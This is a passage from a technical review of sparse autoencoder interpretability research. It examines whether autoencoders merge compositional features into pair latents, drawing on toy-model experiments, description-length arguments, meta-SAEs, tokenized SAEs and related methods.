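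If L1 rewards the wrong thing, one response is to measure simplicity differently. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an autoencoder as a way of sending activations. The sender transmits the latent activations, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild x. The description length is the number of bits needed for the latent activations and the decoder together. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one with the shortest description.

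For each input, the latent activations take at most roughly

L0 × (B + log₂D)

bits, where D is the number of latents in the dictionary and B is the number of bits for one latent's strength. The term log₂D is the cost of saying which latent is active. Fewer active latents shorten the message, but a larger dictionary makes each of them more expensive to name. L1 and L0 ignore that second cost.

If there are five colours and three shapes, with all fifteen combinations equally common and all strengths fixed, naming one of the fifteen pairs takes log₂15 = 3.91 bits. Naming the colour and shape separately takes log₂5 + log₂3 bits, which is also 3.91. The local code's message is therefore no shorter, even though it has one active latent instead of two. By this count the compositional code is simpler, because the receiver has to store only eight directions for it, compared with fifteen for the local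 code.

The difference in storage matters less as the amount of data grows, because the decoder has to be sent only once, while the latent activations have to be sent for every input. Over billions of inputs, as Ayonrinde and colleagues note, the decoder's share of the total becomes negligible. The two codes then need nearly the same storage, whereas an L1 penalty clearly favours pairs.

The paper's example of splitting has two on-off features, A and B. One autoencoder has a latent for each. Another has three latents that never fire together, for A without B, B without A, and both. The second always has a lower L0 because it uses one latent instead of two when A and B occur together. Its description is shorter only if A and B are sufficiently correlated. If each feature occurs on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, the split version takes 0.954 bits per input and the unsplit version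 0.938. Splitting gives the shorter description once A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, compared with the 1% expected by chance. This is a correlation of only about 0.17, so minimising description length would still allow many pair latents.

These figures assume that the sender encodes each latent separately, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do because they want each latent to be understandable without reference to the others. This assumption changes the result for the coloured shapes, where the fifteen pair latents take 5.30 bits per input and the eight single latents take 6.36. Separate encoding wastes bits when only one latent in a group can be active at a time, since the receiver could infer from "red" that the colour is not blue. The compositional code has two such groups, colours and shapes, while the local code has only one. Tokens also exclude each other, as do many subjects,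 so a description-length criterion of this kind could still favour token-in-context latents.

The criterion does rule out absurd dictionaries at the extremes. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that an existing GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, using 7 bits for each latent's strength. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. They also consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that L0 is always 1, and give its description length as 13,993 bits. That figure multiplies the 1,999 bits for naming the latent by the 7 bits for its strength, but their formula adds them, which gives about 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure, although it explains 93% of the variance and the other two are exact.

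They then tested the idea by training autoencoders of different sizes and sparsities directly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and comparing those with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned dots and fragments. Large dictionaries with few active latents learned shapes that resembled whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

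The whole-digit latents are the visual counterpart of pair latents. They appeared in autoencoders that limited L0 directly, without an L1 penalty, so the drift towards whole combinations is not specific to L1. But images of digits have no known list of true features, so strokes are correct only in the sense that they look like sensible parts. The method also chooses among trained autoencoders, so it requires training many of them and does not change which code the penalty favours in each.

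Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a similar measure on their language model, without success. The total information in the autoencoder and the data did not generally match how interpretable the latents seemed. Some autoencoders with hundreds of active latents per token scored better than much sparser ones because their reconstruction error was lower. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing description lengths at a fixed reconstruction error, but they tested their selection method only on the digits.

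## Do sparse autoencoders merge features when the true code is known?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to check whether a sparse autoencoder has merged any of them. Researchers have instead made artificial activations from features they chose, trained sparse autoencoders on them, and compared the latents with those features. If the activations were built with a compositional code and the autoencoder learns latents for pairs of features, the autoencoder must have introduced the pairs.

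### Two colours and two shapes

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test three weeks after Till's post, in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They simplified Olah's coloured shapes example to two pairs of features, such as red and blue, and triangle and square. Every input had one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common.

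They first trained a small network, of the type Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, to compress the four features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. The network stored red and blue as opposite directions on one line, and triangle and square as opposite directions on a perpendicular line. This is a compositional code, in which a red triangle lies on the diagonal between "red" and "triangle" if both are equally strong.

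The team then trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty and four latents on these activations. In one version, the colour and the shape in an input always had the same strength. Five autoencoders that differed only in their random starts all learned mostly diagonal directions, which represent colour-shape pairs, and only one of them learned any true feature. Other learning rates and penalty weights did not solve the problem. In the other version, the two strengths varied independently, and the autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly. Some runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty weight found single features, but other runs reached a lower loss with pairs.

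The L1 penalty accounts for that lower loss. Suppose the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, each drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The four correct directions reconstruct the input with an L1 of a + b, which is 1 on average. The four diagonals also reconstruct it exactly, with an L1 of

(a + b)/√2 + |a − b|/√2 = √2 × (the larger of a and b)

which is 0.94 on average. When a and b are always equal, the saving is much bigger, 29% instead of 6%.

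Latents along the diagonals are also misleading. If an input is strongly red and weakly triangular, the "red triangle" latent cannot reconstruct it alone. The "red square" latent also activates, because "square" and "triangle" are opposite directions in this network.

### Why this case favours pairs

Two colours and two shapes give four features and four pairs, so a dictionary of pairs is no larger than a dictionary of individual features. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 100 pairs but only 20 features, and each pair would occur on 1% of inputs, compared with 10% for each feature. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the individual features once the pairs were rare enough. They left open what would happen to two features that nearly always occur together. A commenter pointed to an earlier experiment by Sharkey and colleagues, which used many more features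 and dimensions and recovered the original features with some settings.

Another commenter objected that the autoencoder receives only the activations, which could equally well have come from a network with features along the diagonals. On this view the autoencoders had succeeded, because their four latents described the data completely. A third commenter argued that the diagonals were the natural choice because they were the principal directions of the data and allowed smaller latent activations. The diagonals do allow smaller activations, but principal component analysis would not single them out, because the variance is the same in every direction in both versions. Anders accepted the criticism of the equal-strength version in particular, since all its activations lie on the two diagonals and the pairs are arguably its true features.

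This objection largely does not apply to a further trial, in which 75% of the inputs contained just one feature. Each feature appeared alone on 18.75% of inputs and each pair on 6.25%, so most of the activations lay exactly on the four correct directions. More of the autoencoders found true features, but many still learned pairs, with no clear trend across learning rates or penalty weights.

The L1 penalty cannot explain those remaining pairs. A single feature of strength a has an L1 of a with the correct directions and 1.41a with the diagonals. If the strengths again run evenly from 0 to 1, the average L1 over all inputs is 0.63 for the correct directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. The penalty is lower for the correct directions when more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. The autoencoders that learned pairs in this trial therefore probably got stuck in a solution that was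 poor even by their own training objective. Till noticed a similar problem in the equal-strength version, where few runs came close to the best possible loss, and suspected that such tiny autoencoders get stuck easily.

Text is more like the inputs with two features than the inputs with one, because every token appears in a context. But text has far more than two tokens and two contexts.

### Penalising overlap between latents

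The extra penalty Till proposed applies to the absolute cosine similarity between every two decoder directions. This similarity is well above zero for pair latents that share a part.

Anders and colleagues tried this on their toy model without success. They first penalised the average cosine similarity between latents, without taking absolute values. The autoencoders still found the same diagonals, because the penalty depends only on the angles between latents. The four diagonals are the four correct directions rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles between them are the same.

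With absolute values, the result was either the diagonals again or a dictionary in which some latents had collapsed onto the same direction. Suppose two latents both point towards "red", and the other two point towards "triangle" and "square". The absolute cosine similarities of one "red" latent with the other three are 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. To become the missing "blue" latent, it would have to rotate past the diagonal, where the sum rises to 3 × 0.71 = 2.12. At "blue" the sum would be 1 again, no lower than at the start, because "blue" is the exact opposite of "red".

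This is a harsh test of the idea because four directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions. The team cautioned that the penalty might still help in other models.

A commenter on Till's post reported a quick trial on a real network, a one-layer transformer like the one Bricken and colleagues had studied. The autoencoder had 8,192 latents, 16 times the width of the MLP. Adding an overlap penalty, applied to the average and the highest cosine similarities, lowered the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828 and raised the number of active latents from about 17 to about 18. Till had reasoned that reconstruction would get substantially worse if the model's feature directions were not close to perpendicular, but it got only slightly worse in this trial. The commenter did not report what the latents responded to, so it is unknown whether a single latent for "the" replaced the separate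 latents for "the" in different subjects.

### The wrong number of active latents

Newer autoencoders set L0 directly and have no L1 penalty, but they can mix features too. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) traced some of this mixing to the choice of L0. They mostly used BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the largest latent activations across a batch of inputs, so L0 averages a chosen value but can vary between inputs.

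Their smaller toy model had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was on for 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another autoencoder started at the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each took on some of feature 0. When feature 0 instead tended to be off while the others were on, their latents took on a negative amount of it.

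A simple case shows why. Suppose feature 1 is on at strength 1, feature 0 accompanies it with probability r, also at strength 1, and the autoencoder may use only one latent. If the latent writes feature 1 alone, the average squared error is r. If it writes feature 1 plus an amount t of feature 0, the error is

r(1 − t)² + (1 − r)t²

The error is smallest at t = r, where it equals r(1 − r). With r = 0.8, adding the typical amount of feature 0 reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.16. In a full autoencoder, the decoder's constant vector supplies the overall average of feature 0, so the latent only has to add the difference between the typical amount and that average. This difference is positive if the two features tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

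The incentive here comes from the reconstruction error, whereas in Till's argument it came from the L1 penalty. The resulting latents also differ from pair latents, which fire only when both parts are present. These latents still fire for one feature but point in a slightly wrong direction. They could still look like a local code, because the latents for features 1 to 4 all share a component of feature 0 and so form a cluster, much like the many latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found.

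In a larger toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 again recovered the features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were affected most. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder also reconstructed the data better than one built from the correct directions, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Researchers often judge autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and here they would choose the wrong dictionary.

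A low L0 early in training also caused lasting errors. When L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, many of the latents remained wrong, whereas an autoencoder whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 found the correct features.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so the researchers looked for a sign of mixing that does not require it. They projected each activation onto every decoder direction, ranked the results, and looked at a value well below those of the latents that should be active. In a correct dictionary, this value should be close to zero because most features are absent from any given input. If the latents are mixtures of features, many of them will overlap with the features that are present, which raises the value. In the larger toy model, the value was lowest at the true L0.

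They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small open language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The autoencoders also did best near this L0 on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks, in which a simple classifier recognises a concept from a few latents. They concluded that most of the openly available autoencoders they looked at were probably too sparse, because their L0 was below 100.

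The evidence for a correct L0 is weaker in the language models than in the toy models. In one layer of Gemma, the score was nearly flat above an L0 of 200, and its minimum was somewhere in that range. In another layer, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent. Neither the score nor the probing tasks can show which features were mixed, or whether a latent for a token in a particular context was one of the mixtures.

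### More features than dimensions

The toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* had fewer features than dimensions, and the features were perpendicular, so there was no superposition to undo. Korznikov and colleagues tested a harder case, with 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. Their autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

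The team tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders. A Matryoshka autoencoder consists of nested dictionaries of increasing size. The team counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200, and the other two types of autoencoder did about as badly, even though all three explained about 67% of the variance. In a second test, some features were thousands of times as common as others, as seems to be the case in language models. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

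They also ran the same four types on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which features are correlated. The benchmark's score is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Type of autoencoder | Features recovered, frequencies equal | Features recovered, frequencies unequal | SynthSAEBench similarity, 20 latents active | SynthSAEBench similarity, 100 latents active |
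|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 | 0.38 |

In the team's own data, the features occurred independently, so no pair was more common than expected by chance. The low recovery rates are therefore little evidence about pair latents. They show that an autoencoder can fail to find a compositional code for other reasons, even with the correct L0 and a latent for every feature. The autoencoders missed rare features, which fits Till's warning, but the data had no frequent combinations for them to represent instead.

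The team also used the frozen autoencoders mentioned earlier to check whether the usual scores would reveal such a failure in a real model, Gemma-2-2b. One baseline had a random encoder and another had a random decoder. In a third, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In a space of over 2,000 dimensions, there is practically no chance that any of the 73,728 latents could reach a given feature direction under that limit.

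This third baseline nevertheless came close to full training on most measures. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training, and scored 0.66 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72. On a test of editing one fact about a city while leaving others unchanged, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. With a completely frozen decoder, the autoencoder explained less than 60% of the variance and did worse on the editing test, but it scored 0.69 on sparse probing, even closer to full training. The fully trained autoencoders always explained more variance than the baselines, so full training does have an effect. But a token-in-context latent could do well on all of these measures without matching a direction that the model uses.

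### New combinations

A dictionary of pairs should poorly represent a pair missing from its training data. If the data contains red squares and blue triangles but no red triangles, no latent will stand for "red triangle", while a dictionary of parts can still combine "red" with "triangle". *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, again with artificial features in superposition.

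Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from one half of the remaining features in the training data and from the other half in the test data. A simple classifier used the latents to judge whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. During training, it could succeed by relying on the features that usually appeared with feature 1, but this shortcut no longer worked on the test data.

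The team compared sparse autoencoders with sparse coding, an older method that has no encoder. For each input, sparse coding starts every latent at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them all to minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty. With the true dictionary, it reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations contained the necessary information. Sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat a linear probe on the raw activations at any size, and a larger training set did not close the gap.

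The errors could come from the encoder, which has only one weighted sum per latent, or from the dictionary. To find out which, the team kept the learned dictionaries and replaced the encoders with sparse coding. Recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong and a better way of choosing latents could not correct them.

Sparse coding also had to learn a dictionary when it was not given the true one. With up to 500 features this worked well, and accuracy on new combinations was 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 5,000 features, the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and it recovered the features no better than the autoencoders did.

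With 100 features, 10 of them active at a time, this method recovered the features almost perfectly from 1,000 examples. It minimises the same kind of loss as a standard sparse autoencoder, so an L1 penalty does not always produce latents for pairs of features. In such data a typical pair occurs on about 1% of inputs and a single feature on about 10%, so a latent for a pair would rarely be useful. As the calculation for scarce latents suggested, whether L1 produces pair latents depends on how common the pairs are.

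Very heavy compression may partly explain the low recovery rates that Korznikov and colleagues found. In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery became possible at roughly 2k ln(n/k) dimensions, for n features with k active. For 3,200 features with 20 active, that is about 200 dimensions, twice as many as Korznikov and colleagues used. Compression cannot be the whole explanation, since TopK found nearly all the directions when the features were equally common.

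On language models, the team could compare the methods only on ordinary text classification, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts. On Gemma-2-2b, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations. The methods rank in the same order as in the toy experiments with few features, but the differences are small and do not measure performance on new combinations. The team also did not examine whether the wrong directions in their toy dictionaries were pairs. Dictionaries of pairs and dictionaries of arbitrary mixtures would both fail on new combinations, so that failure does not distinguish between them.

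### From toy models to language models

The toy experiments show that a sparse autoencoder can turn a compositional code into a local one. In the clearest case, Anders and colleagues' experiment with independent strengths, the network had four separate features and the dictionary had room for all of them, but the autoencoders still learned pairs. The later experiments also show that an autoencoder can have good reconstruction and a plausible L0 even when its dictionary is wrong.

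How often sparse autoencoders merge features in a language model depends on quantities that the experimenters chose themselves, including the number of features, how often each pair occurs, and how steady the ratio between their strengths is. Nobody knows these values for "the" and "physics" in the transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, and measuring them would require already knowing the transformer's features.

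These experiments also planted only compositional codes. They show that pair latents can arise without a local code, which weakens the evidence for a local code but is not evidence against one. To show that the autoencoder merged two features in a particular language model, researchers would need separate evidence that the model has a direction for "the" and uses it in physics text as it does elsewhere.

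## Do other dictionary methods find a more compositional code in real models?

If a language model keeps "the" and "physics" as separate features and a sparse autoencoder merges them, a method without that bias should find the two parts in the same model. Researchers have tried splitting the latents of a trained autoencoder, changing the training penalty, and building the parts into the form of the decoder. These methods often return parts, but some would also do so from a local code, where the model has a separate direction for every pair. Interpreting each method's results therefore requires knowing what it would find in a local code.

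### Splitting latents into smaller parts

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder instead of on a model's activations. This "meta-SAE" has a much smaller dictionary and rebuilds each direction from a few of its units, called meta-latents. If a latent's direction is just the sum of "red" and "triangle", two meta-latents should be enough to rebuild it.

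The first autoencoder had 49,152 latents. The team trained it on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each direction.

Many of the meta-latents look like sensible parts of the latents they came from. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby split into sport, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

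The team tested whether such splits make sense in general by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random latents, so knowing the rough topic would often be enough to pick the right one. The meta-latent descriptions were also based partly on the latents they were meant to identify, but each meta-latent was active on about 85 latents on average, so no single latent contributed much.

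The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an autoencoder and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. So similar directions can be found without the second round of training.

In another experiment, which shows merging more directly, they moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, a procedure they call stitching. Adding a latent with no close match in the smaller dictionary, such as one for "make sure", usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. The other latents duplicated existing ones and had to replace them. Some of these were close to several of the smaller dictionary's latents, and swapping them in almost always lowered L0. This is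 what we would expect from Till's argument if larger dictionaries combine parts so that fewer latents are active.

The meta-SAE result does not establish that the model itself uses a compositional code. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, far more than chance would produce. If the directions were random, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain only about 5% in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. A dictionary fitted to those random directions would do better, but probably would not come near 55%. The latents therefore share a lot of structure. But Bricken and colleagues expected a local code to have related features in clusters, and clustered directions share structure too.

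Suppose the model has a separate direction for "the" in each subject, and half of the squared length of each is common to all of them:

p₍the, physics₎ = √½ u₍the₎ + √½ r₍the, physics₎

Here r is a direction that the model uses only for this pair. A meta-SAE would find u₍the₎, because many latents share it, and a reader would see a latent that "contains" the word "the". But r would stay unexplained. In a compositional code, r would be replaced by a direction for physics, which would also appear in the latents for "a" in physics and "of" in physics.

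An average of 55% is consistent with either case. A dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents is too small to hold every part of 49,152 latents, so lack of room must explain some of the missing 45%. The pair's own contribution may also explain some of it. Separating these causes would require checking whether the same "physics" meta-latent appears in the latents for many different words, and whether the remainder shrinks as the meta-dictionary grows. The paper's examples are a person, a sport and an operating system, so they don't settle the question for function words. Einstein is a particularly poor test because a model could reasonably have a feature for one famous man as well as features for German things and science.

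### Penalising latents that split

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, built the same idea into training. The autoencoder and a meta-SAE learn in turns, ten steps for the first and then five for the second. The autoencoder pays an extra cost for each decoder direction dᵢ that the meta-SAE can rebuild:

exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

where d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's version of the direction and σ² sets how quickly the cost falls as the rebuilding gets worse. With σ² = 1, a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly costs 1, and one of which it captures nothing costs 0.37.

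This penalty discourages a dictionary made entirely of pair latents, because a few shared parts would reconstruct all of them. However, it also discourages latents for those shared parts. If the meta-SAE has a direction for "the", a latent that points exactly along "the" is penalized as much as a latent for "the" in physics. A latent avoids the penalty only if its direction has little in common with the rest of the dictionary, whether or not it represents a part.

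Levinson trained the autoencoders on GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, of which 64 were active on average. The main measure was the phi coefficient, φ, the correlation between two latents' on-off patterns. It is zero if the latents fire together as often as chance predicts. With the best settings, the average size of φ over all pairs of latents was 7.5% lower than in an ordinary autoencoder. The model's descriptions of the latents also became a little more useful. In a test called fuzzing, a judge model uses a description to tell real examples from altered ones, and scores range from −1 to 1, with chance at 0. The average score rose 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, though only 51.6% of the matched latents improved.

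Some of the controls support these results. Training with a meta-SAE but no penalty had no consistent effect, so the penalty seems to cause the change. Levinson also ruled out dead latents and lower firing rates as explanations. But a stronger penalty did not strengthen the effect. At the highest penalty weight, co-occurrence was 2.6% to 3.8% higher than in the ordinary autoencoder.

The baseline is a bigger concern. Its average φ was 0.00227, while four other autoencoders trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, about 5% lower. Those four differed from one another by only about 0.00001, which Levinson takes as a sign that the reduction is not noise. But a 7.5% reduction from the baseline gives about 0.00210, only about 2% below the average of the four.

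Even a large fall in co-occurrence would not show that a dictionary had become more compositional, because a local dictionary can have less co-occurrence than a compositional one. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes, and all hundred combinations are equally common. A compositional dictionary has one latent for each colour and each shape. Two colours never occur together, and neither do two shapes, so φ = −0.11 for those pairs of latents. For a colour and a shape, φ = 0. The average absolute value of φ is 0.053. A local dictionary has one latent for each combination. No two of these latents fire together, but each is so rare that φ is only −0.01, and the average absolute value is 0.010, about a fifth as large. These dictionaries have 20 and 100 latents, whereas Levinson compared dictionaries of equal size.

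The individual cases also suggest pairs. Levinson looked for latents that the penalty had split and found several for words with more than one meaning. The fuzzing scores are in brackets.

| Word | Latent without the penalty | Latents with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| too | all uses (0.73) | "excessively" (0.68); "also" (0.17) |
| let | all uses (0.64) | suggestion (0.65); change of topic (0.27); permission (0.50) |
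| cookies | food and web (0.49) | food (0.55); web privacy (0.35); user tracking (0.54) |
| flash | sudden event (0.60) | sudden event (0.36); Adobe Flash (0.73) |

The last two come from a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, where the autoencoders had not finished training. Six of the ten narrower latents scored lower than the one they came from.

Having separate latents for browser cookies and baked cookies is an improvement, because the two meanings have little in common. But it replaces a latent for a word with latents for that word in particular contexts, as feature splitting does. Levinson considers the objection that the latents have only become more specialised, and answers that genuine splitting would make one old latent fire alongside several new ones. Specialisation would produce the same pattern. No published case shows the opposite and more interesting result, in which one latent for a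 word and one for a subject replace many narrow latents, such as one for "the" in physics.

### A separate vector for every token

Instead of hoping that training will find the token as a part, one can put it into the decoder. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, gave each token t in the vocabulary a vector of its own, ℓ(t), which the decoder adds to the usual sum:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c + ℓ(t)

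The decoder looks up a vector for the current token, and the encoder is unchanged. No latent has to represent that the token is "the", so the latents can represent the rest of the activation. This is close to the compositional formula for a token and a context, except that the rest can also depend on the token.

They did this because some short sequences of tokens are over a million times as frequent as others, so an autoencoder can greatly reduce its average error by memorising the common ones. In a widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 small, they estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstructed common single tokens, and almost 70% mainly reconstructed common pairs of adjacent tokens.

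Autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small reached the same reconstruction error with about 25% fewer active latents when given the lookup vectors. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm replaced activations with reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. Adding the vectors cut the rise from 7.6% to 4.5% in layer 12, from 8.1% to 5.5% in layer 16, and from 15.5% to 12.1% in layer 20. These autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, so longer training might change the gap.

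The saving is too large to come only from the lookup vector replacing one latent. At an L0 of 30, for example, a quarter is seven or eight latents. The saving is also evidence against the most extreme local code, in which the directions for "the" in different subjects have nothing in common. In that code, the best single vector for "the" would be the average over subjects, and with a hundred equally common, perpendicular directions, that average would capture only 1% of their squared length.

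A less extreme local code is still possible, and the comparison has two other limits. First, the lookup table adds about 50,000 vectors, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, to a dictionary of 12,288 latents. A standard autoencoder with that many extra latents might also have needed fewer active ones. Second, the comparison uses activations from the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Later layers add to that embedding, so the architecture puts an additive token part there. Bricken and colleagues found their pair latents in MLP activations, where nothing guarantees such a part.

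It is also unclear what the remaining latents represent. Fewer than 5% of them fired on any single token presented alone. In a small blind rating of 20 latents per autoencoder, those from the tokenized TopK version scored 3.0 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 1.7 without the lookup. But a latent for "the" in physics text would also pass the single-token test, because it would not fire on "the" alone, and it would probably be rated as complex too.

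### Adding an adjective

If a dictionary represents a phrase by its parts, the latents that fire for "shovel" should still fire for "yellow shovel", along with some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, using openly available autoencoders for eight language models, from GPT-2 small to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They put each of 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …", added up to five suitable adjectives one at a time (mostly for colour, size and condition), and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

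Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents. The share rose with the number of adjectives and was higher in later layers, where a single adjective switched off about half. The first adjective usually switched off more latents than any later one.

By contrast, the prediction held well in the toy study, which used autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty on artificial activations made from 10 to 100 features in 50 dimensions. Each feature was present on 20% of inputs, independently of the others. The latents for two features together mostly matched the latents for each one alone, with overlap scores usually between 0.8 and 1. The match also held in 1,000 dimensions once the dictionary was large enough.

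Bolik and colleagues conclude that latents in real models do not combine like items in a bag. But the features in their toy data were independent, unlike those in language, so no pair was common enough to justify its own latent. The difference between the toy and real results could therefore mean either that real models represent combinations differently, or that autoencoders learn merged latents when the data contain frequent combinations.

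Feature absorption is a form of merging that needs no extra latents, so it can happen even when latents are scarce. It changes what two existing latents mean. The same sparsity pressure acts on a general feature and a specific one that never occurs without it, such as sport and rugby. If the "rugby" latent also takes on the direction for sport, the "sport" latent doesn't have to activate on the word "rugby". This reduces the number of active latents by one, just as a pair latent does for a red triangle.

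Absorption could explain lost latents if a more specific latent fired in their place when an adjective appeared. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because the pattern was similar in Matryoshka autoencoders, which reduce absorption. Another reason for doubt is that "yellow shovel" is a rare phrase, so few dictionaries will have a latent for it.

They also considered interference, in which the directions added by an adjective happen to push another latent below its threshold. To imitate this, they added random combinations of decoder directions to the noun's activation. In some layers of the Gemma models, this could switch off as many latents as real adjectives did, but it did not reproduce the rise with depth. In Gemma, most of the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer had inputs near zero, as if the evidence for them had faded. In Mistral-7B, nearly all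 had clearly negative inputs, so a single explanation may not fit every model.

Some of the loss may also come from a change in the word before the noun. In these prompts, the noun directly follows "a" unless an adjective separates them. A latent for a noun that follows an article would therefore correctly switch off when an adjective is added, even in a perfectly compositional dictionary. That would fit the large effect of the first adjective and Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that many latents track pairs of adjacent tokens. Replacing "a" with another short word, without changing the description, would show how much of the loss comes from the neighbouring word.

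Some of the autoencoders fix L0 on every input, as TopK versions do, so each newly active latent has to displace another and some loss of active latents is unavoidable. This can't explain the losses in the other autoencoders, but those losses don't show which code the model uses. "Shovel" latents would switch off in new combinations if the model used a local code, and also if it used a compositional code that was read through a dictionary of merged latents.

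### Decoders with product terms

Another approach keeps the parts and adds a term for what happens when they meet. *PolySAE*, an autoencoder from Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, has an ordinary encoder but a decoder of the form

x̂ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + a similar sum over triples

The product zᵢzⱼ is positive only when both latents are active, which is when a pair latent would fire. But the pair no longer needs its own latent. If "star" and "coffee" are active together, the term b for that pair can supply whatever "Starbucks" has beyond those two latents.

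This form includes both of Bricken and colleagues' hypotheses. If the model only adds its parts, the product terms should be close to zero. If it also represents something specific to each pair, they should be large and improve the reconstruction. Tens of thousands of latents form too many pairs to fit a separate direction for each one independently, so the directions bᵢⱼ all come from a small shared space, often with 64 dimensions. This space can capture broad patterns but not an unrelated direction for every pair.

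Koromilas and colleagues tried three types of autoencoder on four models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. Adding the products left reconstruction error about the same, and a classifier that used the latents to recognise known properties improved by about 8% on average. The strength of the interaction between two latents had almost no correlation with how often they fired together (0.06), whereas in ordinary autoencoders the covariance of two latents had a correlation of 0.82 with how often they fired together.

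Under the sparsity argument, pressure to merge depends on frequency, so the low correlation suggests that the product terms are not a way of storing frequent pairs. Noisy weights would also have a low correlation, but Koromilas and colleagues report that pushing activations along the interaction directions moved the model's output towards the compound meaning. However, the unchanged error gives no sign that the model adds much to each pair beyond the sum. "Starbucks" is also an easy case for a separate direction because its meaning doesn't follow from stars and coffee, whereas the meaning of "the" in a physics text does follow from its parts.

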